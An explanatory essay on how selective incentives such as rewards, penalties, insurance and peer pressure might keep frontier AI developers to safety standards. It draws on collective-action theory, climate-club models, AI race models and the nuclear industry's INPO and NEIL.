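# Selective incentives for sustaining safety standards among frontier AI developers

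## Why restraint among AI developers invites free-riding

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety standards involve testing and protecting these models, and sometimes holding them back, to prevent serious harm. Following a standard takes money and time, while much of the benefit goes to everybody else, including rival developers. Each developer therefore has a reason to save the expense and hope that the others will be careful. A selective incentive is a benefit only for those who contribute to a shared good, or a penalty only for those who do not. Governments, insurers and the developers themselves have begun to try such incentives on AI safety.

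### What a standard asks and what it costs

Most standards for frontier developers contain some version of the same few demands. Before releasing a model, the company must test whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it behaves as intended. If the results are bad or not yet in, the company must delay the release. It must also let outsiders check its work and guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards.

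In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can examine the training process as well as the finished model, and report incidents. As a precedent, he cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank alongside its staff.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, describes what companies may give up to develop AI responsibly. They spend money on data, testing and research into a system's likely effects. They may accept lower performance, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving car to make it safer. They may also forgo a product altogether, such as a facial recognition system that would erode civil liberties. Delay is potentially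 the most expensive sacrifice, because the first company to market can tie customers to its product and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do.

How much a developer loses by delaying depends on how much being first is worth. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, and they know more about the market and the rules by the time they enter. Some of the business literature finds that latecomers often do better. If that held for AI, developers would lose little by showing restraint, and most of the free-riding problem would go away. Askell and colleagues presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic case, in which going first carries at least a moderate advantage.

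### The problem with two developers

A collective good is something that everyone in a group enjoys once anyone supplies it, whether or not they contributed. Economists call such a good non-excludable, because its supplier cannot deny it to some people while others keep it. A lower risk of AI disaster is a collective good for AI developers. An accident at one company could bring public hostility and emergency legislation down on all of them, and the worst accidents would harm everyone. When some developers work to prevent accidents, the others benefit too. A developer free-rides if it enjoys that benefit while leaving the work to others.

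An example with invented numbers shows the temptation to free-ride. Suppose two developers share a risk. A developer who follows the standard gives up 3 units, but lowers the risk enough to benefit each developer by 2 units.

| | B follows the standard | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the standard** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

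If company B follows the standard, company A gets 1 by following it too and 2 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets -1 by following the standard and 0 by cutting corners too. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut corners and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had followed the standard. This happens even though neither company is reckless or misinformed, and each would prefer that the other follow the standard.

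A benefit worth more than 1 unit would reverse both choices if only a developer that follows the standard received it. Giving it to both developers regardless would raise every number in the table equally, so neither choice would change.

### Olson's argument about groups

The economist Mancur Olson made the general case in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many political scientists of the time took it for granted that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. Olson replied that a member deciding whether to contribute compares their own share of the gain with their own cost, and that the gain to the group as a whole does not enter into it. Write V for the value of the good to the whole group, F for the fraction of that value which one member receives, and C for what it costs that member to supply the good. The member will supply it unaided only if

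F × V > C.

In the table, each developer's compliance is worth 4 units to the pair, split equally. A developer therefore gains 2 units from its own compliance, which is less than the 3 units it gives up to comply.

Olson argued that small groups do better, partly because each member's share is larger. With ten equal members sharing the same 4 units, each would get 0.4. Members of a small group also notice when one of them stops contributing, and can respond, whereas one wheat farmer among many thousands can stop contributing unnoticed. Small groups are also easier to organise. Dividing a benefit into shares fits AI risk imperfectly, because one company's safety from disaster doesn't reduce another's. But having more developers still weakens each one's incentive to be careful, because its care has less effect on the total risk.

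Under Olson's inequality, one member can also be large enough to supply the good alone. If A receives 80 per cent of the 4 units instead of half, its share is 3.2, which exceeds the cost of 3, so A follows the standard whatever B does. B receives the remaining 0.8 without following it. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" and noted that its small members tend to exploit the large one. Even then, the group usually gets less of the good than would be best for it, because the large member stops contributing when doing more would no longer bring it a net gain.

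Some large groups had organised anyway, which Olson explained by the rewards and penalties they applied to individuals. When a union wins a wage rise, every worker in the plant gets it, so the rise gives no worker a reason to pay dues. Early unions offered their members insurance against sickness and other misfortunes. Later ones relied more on agreements that made membership a condition of the job, which Olson thought mattered more than the benefits. The American Farm Bureau Federation lobbied for policies that helped farmers whether or not they belonged. Olson argued that farmers joined at first for technical help, and later for the insurance and cooperative trading that state farm bureaus ran largely for their members, and that the lobbying was a by-product of these services.

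Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so by Olson's reasoning they have a reasonable chance of sustaining restraint. It is less clear that a leading developer could act as Olson's large member, which gains enough from a collective good to provide it alone. A leading developer could pay for safety research and publish it for everyone's use, but it could not be careful on its rivals' behalf, and one careless company may be enough to cause an accident.

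### Why the usual pressures may be too weak for AI

Companies in most industries make reasonably safe products without any special scheme, because customers, courts and regulators punish them if they do not. Askell and colleagues asked why these pressures might fail for AI.

Customers can only pay more for safety if they can recognise it, and few buyers can judge a neural network whose own makers struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to learn about irreversible failures. Many of the victims would also not be customers. The paper compares this to a 2018 Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

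Courts cannot easily hold one company liable for diffuse harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Other harm may exceed everything a company owns. Because a developer can lose no more than its total worth, it has no financial reason to treat an accident that would bankrupt it a hundred times over as worse than one that would bankrupt it once. Insurance may not cover the difference. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share sale prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

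Askell and colleagues thought regulation was hard to get right because it requires technical knowledge that regulators may lack, it can lag behind the technology, and companies can move to another country. Their concerns about expertise and speed have held up better than their observation that there was little AI-specific law. That was true in 2019, but the European Union now has its AI Act, with fines tied to company revenue, and California's SB 53 took effect in 2026.

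Competition further weakens the incentive to spend on safety. When one company cuts safety spending to move faster, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their spending too. If they all do so, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised minimum safety standards in older industries.

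They also named five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the table above: both sides gain a lot from cooperating (the 1 in the top left corner), a company that cooperates alone loses little (the −1), a company that exploits the other gains little (the 2), and mutual corner-cutting is bad for both (the 0). The fifth is trust between developers.

In this table, trust doesn't help, because cutting corners is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to follow the standard. Askell and colleagues used a looser definition of the problem, in which each company prefers to cut corners given what it expects the others to do. If the top left payoff rose from 1 to 3 for each developer, perhaps because the public came to trust an industry that is careful throughout, A would prefer to follow the standard if B followed it (3 against 2), and to cut corners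 only if B cut corners. The developers would then need believable assurance about each other, and a private reward would be useful mainly for getting them started. Which situation frontier developers are in is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between requirements, since testing a model for an extra week may not have the same payoffs as pausing its development for a year.

### A developer that waits for the others

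Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company tying its own restraint to that of its rivals. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks, originally committed it to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. A new version in February 2026 changed the approach, and GovAI traced the change to Anthropic's argument that it would fall behind if it slowed. In the policy, Anthropic called the change "driven by a collective action problem", since the overall risk depends on several developers.

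In his September essay, Amodei similarly distinguished between steps a company can take alone and steps that require others to act too. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, which the White House accord of that month also encouraged across the industry. Limiting the pace of AI progress would need coordination among companies, and Amodei added that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

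Anthropic repeated the point to investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The prospectus describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. In passages quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic said that it advocates "industry-wide standards", chiefly for the use of AI to speed up AI development, and warned that such measures "would apply to us" and could slow its growth. It also told investors that regilators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors face.

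In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and interpreted it as a refusal to slow down alone, though those passages do not amount to one. In this reading, Anthropic will accept the evaluators, but the rest of the pacing plan has to cover the whole industry. The September essay supports this reading because it describes only the first step as unilateral.

A company can say that the problem is collective whether it would slow down if others did or would rather not slow down at all, so such statements are weak evidence about motive. Anthropic's conduct is somewhat better evidence. It accepted the evaluators without waiting for other developers, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Still, Anthropic first took alone the step that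 probably reduces its lead only a little, and it is waiting for others before taking the step that could reduce it a great deal, which is roughly what Olson's inequality would predict.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later argued in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI requires a detailed, agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, some reason for the leading developers to follow it, and proof that they are following it. Policymakers can work on these parts separately, but the parts depend on one another. A reward has to be tied to a standard, and without proof it goes to whoever makes the best claims. Proof also makes developers less likely to cut corners, because they are more likely to do so when they suspect each other of cheating, which Brundage thought was already happening.

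For the second part, Brundage prefers a US federal law that fines violators and encourages honest reports of mistakes. A fine is also a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because only violators pay it. Brundage wants private rewards alongside the law, partly because the industry can more easily capture a single source of pressure, and partly because companies fear different things. One may worry about lawsuits and another about insurance premiums.

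Brundage listed several possible rewards of this kind: purchasing requirements set by governments and companies, investors' checks before large investments and loans, insurers' criteria, the choices of consumers who can consult published scorecards, and conditions on importing restricted goods such as high-end computing hardware. Amodei's November essay adds recruitment, since some recruits choose an employer for its safety practices. Other possibilities are access to cloud computing, membership of an industry body, and a safe harbour, meaning a legal rule that reduces liability or penalties for those who meet a stated standard.

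## How large a reward has to be

A reward changes a developer's conduct only if the developer gains more by following the standard and keeping the reward than by cutting corners and risking its loss. That depends on how much the reward is worth and on the withholding party, meaning whoever controls the reward and must refuse it to developers that do not comply. If the withholding party misses most breaches, or also takes the reward away from developers that comply, the reward has to be much larger to have the same effect.

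### The compliance condition

S is the value of the benefit to the developer, which is usually less than the benefit's price. A contract that brings in $2 billion and costs $1.5 billion to fulfil is worth at most $0.5 billion, and less if the developer could have sold the same computing power to another customer.

A developer that breaches the standard loses the benefit, worth S, with probability p. Normally p is below 1, because the party that can withhold the benefit may miss the breach, or notice it and do nothing. A developer that breaches therefore keeps (1 − p)·S on average.

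A developer that complies can lose the benefit as well. An auditor may make a mistake, a new minister may dislike the company, or the programme may run out of money. Write q for the probability of this. Complying leaves the developer with (1 − q)·S on average, minus C, the net cost of following the standard:

C = direct cost + profit lost to delay − the developer's own share of the safety gained.

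The developer therefore complies when

(1 − q)·S − C ≥ (1 − p)·S,

which rearranges to the compliance condition:

(p − q)·S ≥ C.

In the earlier table of two developers, following the standard cost a company 3 units and returned 2 to it, so C was 1. If the withholding party never makes a mistake, p is 1 and q is 0, and the condition requires only that the benefit be worth at least 1 unit.

The condition omits a third choice open to the developer, which is to pretend to comply. It also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million, but a company that could not survive without the benefit would be less willing to risk losing it.

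Suppose that, to comply, a developer would spend $0.4 billion on testing and security and lose $1.2 billion in profit by releasing its model later, but would value the reduction in its own accident risk at $0.3 billion. C is then $1.3 billion. Suppose also that the benefit is worth $2 billion and that a compliant developer still has a one-in-ten chance of losing it.

| Chance of losing the benefit after a breach (p) | Chance of losing it despite complying (q) | Incentive to comply, (p − q)·S | Does it cover C? |
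|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | $1.0 billion | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | $1.4 billion | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | $1.2 billion | No |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | $1.2 billion | No |

With q at 0.1, compliance pays once p reaches 0.75. If the withholding party cannot raise p above 0.6, it would have to offer a reward of $2.6 billion instead of $2 billion.

The last two rows show two ways the successful case can fail. In one, the withholding party catches fewer breaches, and in the other, it more often takes the benefit from a developer that did nothing wrong. Wrongly taking the benefit weakens the incentive as much as missing breaches does, because a developer that expects to lose a contract whatever it does has less to lose by cutting corners. When q equals p, no reward is large enough. Stricter checks don't necessarily help. An audit that fails more companies, compliant or not, raises both p and q, so it strengthens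 the incentive only if p rises by more than q.

### Why rewards become expensive when everyone complies

The sociologist Pamela Oliver's *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980) derives a similar condition for joining a collective effort. The reward for joining plus the punishment for staying out must exceed the cost of joining minus what the person gains from their own contribution. In her model, the cost and the gain can vary with the number of others who join, but there is no equivalent of p and q, so every incentive reaches the right person.

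In that condition rewards and punishments are interchangeable, because a developer has the same reason to comply whether it gains $2 billion by complying or loses $2 billion by refusing. They differ in how much they cost whoever supplies the incentive. Suppose k of n members cooperate and each reward or punishment costs M to administer. Rewarding the members who cooperate then costs M × k in total, and punishing the others costs M × (n − k). With six developers and M at $2 billion, rewarding all six for complying costs $12 billion, while a threat that all six heed costs only what it takes to keep it believable. If just one developer complies, the reward costs $2 billion and the punishments cost $10 billion. The totals are equal when half the group cooperates.

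Rewards therefore suit goods that a few contributors can supply for everyone, such as lobbying or a newsletter. Punishments suit efforts that fail unless almost everyone takes part. Oliver's examples include strikes, vaccination and compulsory car insurance. In AI, a few well-rewarded companies could produce safety research for the whole industry, but a standard meant to prevent a catastrophe needs nearly every frontier developer to follow it.

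Oliver also observed that when nearly everyone in a group receives a reward, its members come to treat it as a normal part of belonging, and losing it feels like a punishment. If nearly all developers need to comply, it would thus be better to make an existing benefit, such as eligibility for public contracts, conditional on meeting the standard than to pay each developer a new bonus. Another way to keep the cost down is to choose a reward that costs about the same however many people receive it, such as Oliver's example of a famous singer at a protest rally. A safe harbour comes close, since a legislature spends little more to protect six companies than to protect one. Prestige, however, loses value as more people share it, and a title for the safest developer cannot motivate all of them at once.

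Punishments have their own weaknesses. When compliance is high, catching the last few offenders may not seem worth the expense. Enforcement lapses, more members defect, and the authorities have to start again. Oliver saw this cycle in law enforcement and school vaccination, where a lapse can be put right, but with AI a serious accident could happen during the lapse. People also resent punishment and may retaliate or cooperate less afterwards. Supplying either kind of incentive benefits the whole group, so everyone who could supply it would rather someone else did it.

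### How large a penalty made countries join

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated how large a penalty would have to be in a real free-riding problem. Countries that cut carbon emissions bear the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would each maintain an agreed minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He used a model of 15 countries and regions to test four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, combined with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

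In one worked example, the United States decides whether to join a club of the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off, which is its C. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year if it stayed out and gain $36.7 billion from trade if it joined, because it could then tax the remaining outsiders. The difference, $52.3 billion, corresponds to S, so joining would leave the country $44.1 billion a year better off. Most of that incentive comes from taxing non-members and shrinks as they join. But even if every other region had joined, a 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year for staying out, which is still more than $8.2 billion.

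No region joined when the tariff was zero. When Nordhaus started the simulation with the countries that had taken on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without such penalties, that coalition collapsed too. When the club required a carbon price of $12.50 or $25, tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent were enough to bring in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. With mid-range tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff.

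The stricter club fails because the cost of meeting its demands rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff stays the same. Similarly, a tougher standard for AI developers would raise C without changing S, so a government that doubles its demands without increasing the benefit could end up with fewer companies following any standard.

A possible compromise is to ask less of some members. Iverson (2024) modelled a club with two tiers, in which countries in the second tier must match a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. In the model, only the United States and the European Union formed the first tier. The arrangement achieved four and a half times as much abatement as countries would acting separately, but only a third of the efficient amount.

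Nordhaus's small tariffs are probably too encouraging a precedent for AI. A tariff benefits the country that imposes it, at least while it is low, so members want to enforce the rules. A government that refuses to buy the most capable model, or a cloud company that turns away a large customer, loses something. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that countries would amend trade law to allow the tariffs. In his model, everyone can see who is a member, so it has no equivalent of p or q.

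### What slowing down costs a developer

For AI, the hardest part of C to estimate is the profit a company loses by falling behind. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies as AI increasingly automates AI research. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Spending more brings its profits sooner and improves its chance of becoming the market leader, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies. Each company considers only its own third of the added expected loss.

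Gan took the main inputs from a published scenario and presented them as illustrations, not as estimates of the real risk. When the three companies race, they finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent.

The formulas also give the size of the reward needed to keep a company cautious. One month of delay costs a company about 2.75 per cent of its expected value, mostly by reducing its chance of leading the market. At racing speed, the company's own benefit from the reduced danger offsets this loss, so the first small step towards caution costs it almost nothing. At the slow, coordinated pace, most of the danger has already gone, and another month of delay returns less than 0.1 per cent. Keeping a company at that pace would take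 a reward worth roughly 2.7 per cent of its value for each extra month. For a hypothetical company worth $500 billion, that is about $13 billion a month, far more than the $2 billion benefit in the earlier example.

This figure depends heavily on the inputs. Gan also ran the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the same calculation then gives about 0.5 per cent, or $2.5 billion a month. Part of the drop comes from the method, since Gan assumed how fast the companies race and then chose the strength of competition that would produce that speed. The general pattern, in which C starts small and grows as the standard requires more delay, seems more robust. Private benefits could plausibly cover the cost of extra testing, but much less plausibly the cost of years of slower development.

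Gan's results also suggest that rewarding one developer may not be enough. When one company alone slowed to the coordinated pace, the other two slowed only a little, and the risk fell by only 27 per cent as much as it would have under a common rule. When Gan instead made every company raise its spending on safety from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, they used some of the extra safety to race faster. The risk fell from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would have fallen to about 4 per cent if a common rule had also limited their speed. A reward for safety spending alone could lose part of its effect in the same way.

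C can be positive even without a race. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, and found that the company may spend too little on safety because those businesses do not pay it for the full benefit.

C can also be negative. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If either gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Without any reward, the firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and each can hold back in its own interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, so a temporary reward might be enough to move the firms from racing to restraint. Restraint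 is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Rewards, sanctions and pledges in models of the race

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and collaborators have modelled the incentives. Their papers build on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which companies compete in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A careful company pays for safety and moves at speed 1, while a careless company pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. If the careless company wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

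The outcome depends on how likely that disaster is. If carelessness makes a company s times as fast, two careful companies earn more than two careless ones when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. Careful behaviour spreads without help only when the chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless company that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. At chances between the two thresholds, the companies would be better off if both were careful, but careless behaviour still spreads.

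*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful companies that can give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. They can slow a careless rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct, or speed up a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment worked under a wider range of conditions than rewards, even when the punisher lost as much speed as the target. Rewards worked only when the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. According to the paper's formula, a reward that adds 3 units of speed to the recipient and takes 1.5 from the giver lowers the upper threshold from 78 to 44 per cent. But companies that gave rewards nearly died out, because careful companies that accepted rewards and gave none did better. Oliver had pointed to the same difficulty 40 years earlier.

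Strong punishment that placed little burden on the punisher also suppressed fast development when the risk was low and speed was beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore favoured rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown, and sanctions once it is clearly high. Their advice depends on assuming that a disaster harms only the careless company, which is a poor assumption for frontier AI. If the model included harm to rivals and the public, speed would be beneficial in fewer cases and the argument against punishment would be weaker.

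Voluntary pledges offer a way to punish selectively. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which companies can promise to be careful, and only those that sign and then cheat are punished. Most signatories are careful only when the other company has also signed, so refusing to sign gives a company no easy advantage. Open risk-takers prevailed when the danger was low, signatories that punished cheats in part of the middle range, and companies that were careful without signing when the danger was high. When punishment reduced the punisher's payoff as much as the cheat's, some companies signed and cheated anyway.

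In this model, the reward for signing is the other company's restraint, which is easy to withhold when there are only two companies. Among six developers, a signatory that raced to punish one holdout would also endanger the four others that had kept their word. The paper says results should be similar with more players, but leaves pledges among many companies to future work.

An experiment with human players suggests that C also changes during a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A reward large enough at the start may therefore be too small for a developer that later falls behind. The players were not running companies, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. *Social physics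 in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this literature, noted that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all arms race. It listed users' trust and public scandals among the influences that researchers do not yet understand.

Someone must also have a reason to keep the probability p high. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied a system in which AI companies must hire private regulators, and each regulator decides whether to pay for good detection methods. If the government pays regulators only for the breaches they catch, good detection persuades companies to behave safely, the payments end, and the regulators stop investing in detection. Bova and colleagues recommended paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. The government must then be able to discover what the regulators missed. Outsiders could help.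 *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators to a similar game. They pay to investigate developers or regulators, and gain reputation when they judge a system's safety correctly.

In the models of sanctions and private regulators, nobody punishes a careful company by mistake, which amounts to setting q at zero. This understates the necessary reward. With p at 0.8, the developer in the invented example would need about $1.6 billion to comply if q were zero, and $2.6 billion if q were 0.3.

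## How to tell whether a benefit can be withheld

Five questions help to predict whether a developer would really lose a benefit after a breach:

1. Does an identifiable party control the benefit?
2. May that party lawfully refuse it on safety grounds?
3. Does refusing serve the party's own interest?
4. Would the developer struggle to find a substitute?
5. Can the party see whether the developer complied?

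Most of the answers are matters of degree, but one clear no is usually enough to sink a scheme.

### What goes wrong when an answer is no

Public goodwill is valuable to a developer, but no one can promise it in return for compliance or cancel it after a breach, because millions of people form their own opinions. Access to government datasets can be withheld, since the agency that holds the data can turn a developer away. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes giving developers with strong safety records access to these datasets for safety research.

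A party may control a benefit but have no right to withhold it. Competitors who agree to shut out a careless rival, for example, risk breaking antitrust law. If a court is likely to restore the benefit, the developer's lawyers will know that in advance, so threatening to withhold it does little.

Even when refusal is lawful, a supplier that turns away a careless developer loses the sale, which gives the supplier its own reason to free-ride. In the earlier example, the benefit was worth $2 billion, complying cost $1.3 billion and q was 0.1. If the supplier notices 80 per cent of breaches but acts on only half of those, p is 0.4 and the incentive to comply is $0.6 billion, less than half the cost of complying.

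S is the difference in value between the benefit and the developer's next best option, so substitutes reduce it. A developer that can replace a $2 billion benefit with one worth $1.7 billion loses only $0.3 billion if the benefit is withheld, so even perfect enforcement would not make it spend $1.3 billion on compliance.

If the withholding party can't see what developers do, it has to judge them by what they show. Developers can then get the benefit through symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible form of a standard, such as a policy or certificate, without the conduct behind it. The party will refuse careful and careless developers about equally often, so p will be barely above q. However, the party can rely on someone else's inspections. In the US nuclear industry, one organisation inspected the plants and another insured them.

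### How the nuclear industry inspected itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit. They had a strong motive, because an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the owners of the best. The standard history of the episode, for which Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people, is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) to describe this position. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former nuclear executive, reports that about 100 planned plants were abandoned after the accident.

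The US Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for a single inspection. Each team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. The inspectors watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, engineering, training and how staff dealt with mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to make satisfying a checklist their goal.

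The inspectors were hard to fool because many of them ran similar plants. INPO also matched industry salaries, which government inspectorates usually cannot do. Utilities funded INPO according to how many reactors they owned. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million per reactor.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of grades were 1s, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3s or 4s. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

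### What a bad grade cost

Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a grade of 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a grade of 1. Executives sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant, and the pressure could also push out poor managers. The grades were confidential outside this group.

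Judged by the five questions, the respect of other chief executives was easy to withhold. The executives decided for themselves whom to respect, and no law stopped them from thinking less of a colleague. They had reason to press the laggards because an accident anywhere would hurt them all. No executive could find a different set of peers, and everyone could see from the grades who was falling behind. Rees emphasizes this peer pressure, with chapters on "industrial morality" and "communal pressure".

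The grades also affected insurance. Utilities insured their plants against damage, decontamination costs and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL could read the ratings at INPO's office but not copy them, and it charged better-rated sites less. It also expected every licence holder to belong to INPO, and any that left to report it and show how it would get equivalent oversight. None had ever left, but the Oil Spill Commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any that did.

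An actual policy was a little less strict. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Wilson, 2002) is a letter to the federal regulator enclosing the insurance policies of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. The main policy ended automatically if INPO suspended or cancelled the operator's membership and NEIL did not hear of it within five business days. If the operator reported the change in time, it kept its cover, although NEIL's board could cancel any policy with 60 days' notice. NEIL could also inspect the plant and ask the operator to correct a dangerous condition. If the operator did not, NEIL could immediately suspend cover for any accident caused by that condition.

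The owners of the two reactors paid only $1.3 million a year for the first $500 million of cover, so a discount on that premium for a good rating cannot have mattered much to them. Losing all three policies, which together provided $2.75 billion of cover, would have been far more serious. The threat of exclusion, which NEIL never had to carry out, therefore probably provided most of the financial incentive.

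NEIL had several reasons to take that threat seriously. After a large loss it could charge every member extra, so each member had a direct stake in how careful the others were. The South Texas policy capped this charge at five times the annual premium, or $6.6 million, and the credit rating agency AM Best later put the limit at ten times. A utility would also have had trouble finding cover elsewhere, since NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). The policy gave NEIL the contractual right to refuse, and INPO supplied the information. NEIL's own interest in refusing is doubtful, because the companies it might have to exclude were also its owners.

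### What the regulator added

INPO took years to build its authority. Wallace recalled that some members challenged it during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more power. Its best-known success also depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but for more than two years the company failed to satisfy it. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to the campaign group TMIA. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for restarting the plant. Even in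 January 1988, when the company forwarded to the NRC a letter from Pate about the plant's "serious performance problems", it said the letter raised no new substantive issues (Austin 1988). Several top executives lost their jobs that year.

Peer pressure alone had not been enough at Peach Bottom. The shutdown order stopped the plant from earning money, and INPO's criticism then made it hard for the same managers to reopen it. Such an order also gave NEIL the right to suspend insurance without notice. INPO normally did not share its findings with the NRC, which probably made plants more candid, but it did tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. The two organisations still work together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

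The NRC and INPO could both fail at once, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion there to draft an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held back, partly to spare the plant's finances, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The following February, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel of the reactor vessel. INPO had not prevented the damage either. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have accused both bodies of inspecting some plants too leniently, and have asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

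### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

By most measures the plants became much safer. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave to the Oil Spill Commission. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 a typical reactor produced about 91 per cent and had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

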